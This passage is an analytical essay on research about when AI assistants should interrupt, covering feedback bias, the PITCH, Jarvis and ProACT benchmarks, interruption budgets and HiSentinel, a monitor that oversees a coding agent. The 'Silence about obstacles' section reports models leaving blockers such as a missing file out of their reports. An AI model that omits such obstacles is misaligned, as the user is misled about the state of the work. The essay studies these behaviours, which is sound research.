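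The code editor Cursor uses such training for its Tab model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that the model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays the prediction if it is confident enough. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company keeps retraining it on which suggestions users accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. When the model displays nothing, there is no acceptance or rejection to record.

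Cursor reports that a new version of its model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the company seems to have removed mostly unwanted ones. But the figures don't measure how often the model stayed silent when a programmer would have welcomed a suggestion.

Training on reactions can push a model towards silence because users can react only to the suggestions it makes. Rejections correct a model that wrongly predicts users will welcome a suggestion, but a model that wrongly predicts rejection stops making the suggestion and gets no more evidence. Suppose users would accept certain kinds of suggestion 60% of the time, and the model drops any kind that users reject the first three times. It will drop about 6% of these kinds through bad luck and never try them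 again. Security teams' exclusions build up in much the same way, because teams add them and rarely remove them.

Theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, because a taster finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting it. In the formal version, set out in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner sees the correct answer after predicting "yes" and nothing after predicting "no". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many mistakes the missing answers cause. If one of the rules the learner is considering is perfect, and the learner always sees the answer, its mistakes either stop at some point or grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Without the answers after "no", mistakes can also grow with the square root of that number, so 100 times as many decisions bring 10 times as many mistakes.

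This result combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't measure a bias towards silence. None of these studies measures how much quieter an assistant becomes when it learns from user reactions, or how many useful messages it stops sending. Nama and colleagues did count misses, but their models learned from labelled examples, not from reactions. The worry about this bias is well founded, but nobody has established how large the bias is.

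Fu and colleagues try to correct for selective feedback by weighting the reactions. If an assistant speaks in only 1 of 10 similar situations, each reaction it gets there counts ten times. Like Giacchetta and colleagues' method, this works only if the assistant sometimes speaks in every kind of situation, so it doesn't work for an assistant that never speaks below a fixed threshold.

### Learning from what happened next

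Shadow mode can supply some of the missing labels if the designer checks what happened after the moments when the model would have stayed silent. If a programmer spends an hour undoing an edit that the model would not have commented on, the model probably should have spoken. In medicine, a later diagnosis or drug reaction could serve the same purpose.

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used later outcomes to train HiSentinel, a model that monitors an AI coding agent. Before each action, HiSentinel decides whether to let the agent proceed, send it back with advice or pause for a human. During training, a larger "teacher" model also has access to what happened after the action. HiSentinel learns to match the teacher's judgement using only what was known beforehand, and only in cases where the later information improved that judgement.

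On 50 programming tasks, the agent solved 15 alone and 22 with HiSentinel. It solved 17 with a version that had no teacher and 18 with one whose teacher wasn't shown later outcomes. Both versions raised fewer false alarms than HiSentinel but missed more necessary interventions. Showing the teacher later outcomes therefore seems to have made HiSentinel more likely to speak when it should.

With 50 tasks, the difference between 18 and 22 could easily be luck. A change meant only to save computation also reduced the result from 22 to 18. The finding may not carry over to human users either, because alert fatigue played no part in the tests. Zhao and colleagues note that a coding agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, so false alarms did less harm than misses in their tests.

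Later outcomes also show only what happened without the message. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are judgements made in hindsight, not measured differences between speaking and staying silent. A programmer who undid an edit might have ignored a warning about it, and some misses are never discovered.

Tang and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by randomizing whether the assistant speaks at many separate moments, where this is safe and ethical. But if the assistant would otherwise stay silent at 500 moments a day and speaks at a random 1% of them, the user gets five extra interruptions a day, most of them useless.

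An expert can sometimes check the cases where a system stayed silent without disturbing the user. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a program that decides when to ask an expert for the right answer. It also asks about a random sample of the cases where it predicts no error, and it samples more heavily when some kinds of cases are much rarer than others.

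## Testing whether language models speak at the right time

Later events can sometimes show that an assistant should have spoken, but they rarely show when. If a group is planning a trip by chat, a note about hotel prices is distracting before anyone has mentioned hotels and useless once the group has booked one. There may be a dozen acceptable moments in between, and members may prefer different ones. The transcript can't show which moment was best, because it records what people wrote, not when they would have welcomed a message from the assistant.

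Accuracy is also a poor measure when most moments call for silence. In one of the tests below, a model that never spoke would be right on about 95% of turns. Speaking too often can also go unnoticed, as it did with PRISM, which hardly ever stayed silent.

### PITCH: asking the people who were in the chat

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had people judge when an AI should have spoken in their own conversations. Their test, PITCH, uses 35 typed chats among 89 people, mostly researchers and students. Groups of two to four spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research question or planning a trip or event. They then reread the chat and wrote factual messages that would have helped. For each message, every member of the group marked the best turn for it and the earliest and latest acceptable ones, or said that it should not appear at all. They could revise their answers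 after seeing everyone else's. This produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments.

For 77% of the messages, everyone in the group accepted at least one of the same turns, but they all chose the same best turn for only 30%. Some messages suited two places in the conversation, such as a suggestion about snacks that fitted both where food first came up and where the group returned to it much later. Some of this agreement came from comparing answers. A participant's best turn matched that of 31% of the others in the group before the comparison and 41% after it.

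Wang and colleagues therefore accept several right answers. A model's choice counts as an exact match if it is anyone's best turn, and as acceptable if it falls within anyone's range. The model is given one of the participants' messages, reworded to remove clues about where it belongs, and only has to place it. In the live version of the test, the model sees the chat one turn at a time and decides after each turn whether to send the message, which it can't take back.

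| | Exact match | Acceptable to someone | Acceptable to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, seeing the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Paid outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which at least one turn suited the whole group. The model rows average results from 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live test, exact matches ranged from 6.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 32.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, whose makers have since released newer models.

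The models' typical mistake was speaking too early. They sent 46.4% of their messages before anyone's acceptable range began, and only 1.0% after every range had ended. Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases, the only reason was that the message fitted the current topic, and the model considered waiting in just 0.14%.

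The rule that a yes is final makes early mistakes very likely. Suppose a model wrongly answers yes at 3% of turns, and the acceptable range begins after 20 turns. The chance that it has already spoken by then is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real errors aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but a model could be right at nearly every turn and still speak too soon about half the time. Any assistant that monitors a conversation continuously has this problem. The prompt may have made it worse, because it described the models as having information that could help the group but didn't include any downside to sending it too early.

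People found the live task hard too. The outsiders sent 39.7% of the messages too early, and their lead over the models in exact matches is small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives the number of their placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, but neither sample is large enough to show whether the lead is real. Wang and colleagues excluded people who had picked the first available turns without regard to the chat. This is reasonable quality control, but it lowers the human rate of early messages, and nobody screened the models in the same way. PITCH is therefore better evidence that live timing is difficult than that models are worse at it than people.

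PITCH is also mainly a test of *when* to speak. Participants wrote messages they thought would help, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were against showing a message, so a model that always sent the message at some point would nearly always be right about *whether* to speak. People also judged each message as if it were the only interruption, so the results can't show when repeated interruptions become annoying.

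### Jarvis: planting errors that someone may or may not correct

Testing whether a model speaks at the right time requires moments when silence is clearly right. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) created such moments for a speech agent that joins online meetings. The agent reads a document beforehand and should step in if the group misstates a fact from it or can't recall one.

After each turn, a language model checks whether the discussion contains such a problem, and another check looks for signs that the participants have already solved it. Ordinary program code tracks open problems and normally lets Jarvis speak only after the model has detected the same problem twice and nobody has corrected it. Jarvis must also find a supporting sentence in the document before it speaks.

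To test this, Oh and colleagues had language models write discussions of 180 research papers, with 24 planted events for each paper. Many of the events come in pairs that start the same way. For example, a false claim goes unchallenged in one discussion, but in another the speaker corrects it two turns later. An agent that only detects false claims would wrongly interrupt the second discussion.

| What happens | Number of events | Right response | How often Jarvis gave it |
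|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers a question | 1,800 | Speak | 91% |
| Nobody corrects a false claim | 720 | Speak | 77% |
| Someone answers the question | 720 | Stay silent | 97% |
| The speaker corrects the false claim | 720 | Stay silent afterwards | 97% |

The other 360 events were questions that the paper didn't answer, and Jarvis invented an answer to 2.5% of them. When it spoke about an unanswered question or a false claim, it was at least partly correct more than 95% of the time.

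Jarvis's restraint came mainly from waiting. When Oh and colleagues removed the delay and the check for corrections, Jarvis stayed silent for only 16% of the claims that speakers went on to correct, and spoke before the correction in 80% of cases. But the planted corrections always came two turns after the claim, which suits an agent that waits about that long, and people in a real meeting may take longer.

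Jarvis also missed some false claims because it waited. It stayed silent on 166 of the uncorrected false claims, and in 44 of these cases it had waited for another sign of the problem and never came back to it. Most of the 166 were facts taken from a different paper. Jarvis could catch these only by noticing that they were missing from its own document, which is harder than spotting a changed number.

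Oh and colleagues then tried Jarvis in 14 live meetings with 23 participants. A member of the research team led each meeting and planted errors, and participants made some of their own. Jarvis missed 31 of the 102 errors that people didn't correct first (about 30%). Only one of its 164 interventions was wrong, although 15 were only partly right. Jarvis's silence is some evidence that a claim is true. If 5% of claims are false and Jarvis misses 30% of those, a claim that it lets pass has about a 1.6% chance of being false. Oh and colleagues' warning to users that its "silence guarantees nothing" is therefore a little too strong, but users would be unwise to skip a check on an important number because Jarvis had said nothing.

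In some parts of the meeting, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. Ten participants preferred this, five wanted Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. Raising a hand avoids much of the timing problem in PITCH, because the group chooses when Jarvis speaks. The usual wait was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten lasted more than 50. In ten cases, someone stated the fact before Jarvis could, sometimes after reading its pending answer on the screen. That is a good outcome in a research meeting, but a pilot accelerating for takeoff can't wait 50 seconds for an urgent warning.

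### ProACT: speaking only when a group is stuck

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a different standard. An assistant should speak only if the group's work is breaking down, for example because members have forgotten a constraint or keep repeating the same argument. Even then, it should stay silent if they are already fixing the problem. The paper has 3,244 test cases, of which 2,444 came from real software discussions and meetings and 800 were synthetic. The correct response is to speak in half the cases and stay silent in the rest. Language models proposed these labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the disputed or unclear cases.

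ProACT has a language model first diagnose any breakdown, then either stay silent or write a short message suited to it. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary chat, in which the same model simply writes the next reply. At moments labelled for silence, GPT-5.4 replied every time in ordinary chat and 39.3% of the time with ProACT. This is a large improvement on a very weak baseline, since the model has no option to stay silent in ordinary chat. A fairer comparison would add that option without the rest of ProACT.

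This restraint also meant that ProACT stayed silent at about 28% of the moments labelled for speech, judging from the reported figures. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, rated 83.5% of these silences acceptable, usually because the participants were already dealing with the problem. Yang and colleagues conclude that many of the apparent misses were sensible.

That may be true, but the judge was also lenient in the other direction, accepting about 65% of ordinary chat's replies at moments labelled for silence. If the judge accepts most replies at moments labelled for silence and most silences at moments labelled for speech, either the labels or the judge must often be wrong, and neither is then good evidence about timing. Nobody asked the people in the discussions, whose answers could have helped to settle this, as they did in PITCH.

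### Interruption budgets: charging for each question

A test can also put a price on attention, like the cost of interruption in the decision rule. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, did this for agents that handle customer-service and shopping tasks and can ask the customer questions. An *interruption budget* caps the number of optional questions per task. Each question also has an attention cost:

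cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability.

A language model scores the last two terms from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the customer has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Suppose a clearly worded question has a reading effort of 0.2. If it asks which size the customer wants, avoidability might be 0.1 and the total 1.3. If it asks the customer to confirm the only order on the account, avoidability might be 0.8 and the total 2.0.

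To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation the formula scored higher more tiring 75% of the time. They found the one with more words in its questions more tiring only 57% of the time, which suggests that pointless questions tire people more than long ones.

The main experiment covered eight models and four kinds of task, with language models playing the customers. With no cap, agents averaged 49.4 out of 100.

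| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents with a cap kept 86% to 94% of their total score. They acknowledge that this makes the caps look better than they are, because agents earned most of their points without asking anything. The last column better shows what customers lose when an agent asks less.

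A firm limit worked much better than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on attention by only 16%. The value of the questions varied greatly between models. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

Agents with a cap did better still if they checked each question against a record of what the customer had already said. This cut the demand on the customer's attention by another 13%, with little loss in score. Without the record, reviewing questions made results slightly worse at the same level of demand, since an agent can't recognise a repeated question if it has lost track of the answer.

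The formula can score only the questions that an agent asks. In the shopping tasks, customers had an average of 7.1 requirements they hadn't mentioned, and even agents with no cap discovered only 31% of them. The agents' main fault there was failing to ask useful questions, which a test that measured only the burden on customers would have missed.

### Silence about obstacles

An agent can also leave something important out of a report that the user has asked for. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, two new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls such an obstacle a "blocker" and has a section called "Blocker Deception".

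OpenAI also advertises that the new models use fewer output tokens. Training them to be brief may have taught them to leave out bad news, but OpenAI has not shown such a link. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but this protects only people who use the models with those instructions.

Suppose someone asks an agent to update a sales forecast with last month's figures. The file is missing, so the agent uses older figures and reports that the forecast is ready. The user will naturally assume that nothing went wrong. Mentioning the missing file would add one sentence to a report the user is already reading, so it would hardly interrupt them, and the usual argument for silence doesn't apply. If a test penalised only unnecessary messages, the agent could score well by leaving that sentence out.

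### How far the results apply to clinics, cockpits and security centres

Problems are much rarer in many professional settings than in these tests, so false alarms would matter more. In 180 conversations of 60 turns each that contained no errors or open questions, Jarvis spoke 51 times, about 0.5% of turns. The share of its interventions that are justified would depend on how often problems occur. The table shows this share for Jarvis, assuming it catches 77% of real problems, as it did with false claims, and gives the same calculation for GPT-5.4 with ProACT.

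| Moments that call for speech | Jarvis: justified interventions | ProACT: justified interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The two tests define a moment differently, so the columns don't show which system is better. Both error rates would be too high for a security centre where 1 alert in 10,000 is part of an attack. But in clinics like Penda Health's, errors were common enough that an adviser could speak often and still be right most of the time.

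Misses also matter more in a clinic or cockpit, where one could lead to a death, than in a planning chat, where one might mean a more expensive hotel. A test should therefore weight misses by the harm they allow. A fixed cap on interruptions would be dangerous for urgent warnings, because the system might reach the cap before the warning that mattered. In security, an attacker could use up the cap deliberately by setting off harmless alerts first. Zhang and colleagues exempt questions that company policy requires, such as identity checks, and a professional system would need a similar exemption for emergencies.

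PITCH measures when participants would welcome a message, which is a sensible standard for a chat about a holiday but less suitable for expert work. In medicine, people can welcome advice that does little good, as the Nigerian health workers seem to have done. Experts may also reject a reminder that a beginner would find useful, so a test needs users with the right level of knowledge.

When a warning is acceptable in these settings often depends on events rather than users' preferences. The A330's airspeed alert should come before 80 knots or wait until after takeoff, and Penda's advice had to arrive after the clinician finished a note but before the patient heard the plan. Testers can work out these limits in advance and count a warning outside them as an error, even if users say they would have welcomed it.

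Oh and colleagues' paired events would be fairly easy to adapt. In a simulated clinic, one patient record could contain a dangerous dose that the doctor has overlooked, and an otherwise identical record could show that the doctor has already reduced it. Flight simulators and staged attacks could provide similar pairs. Testers would still need long stretches of ordinary work to measure false alarms, because a system that raises 1 false alarm in 1,000 moments would probably raise none in a test of 100.
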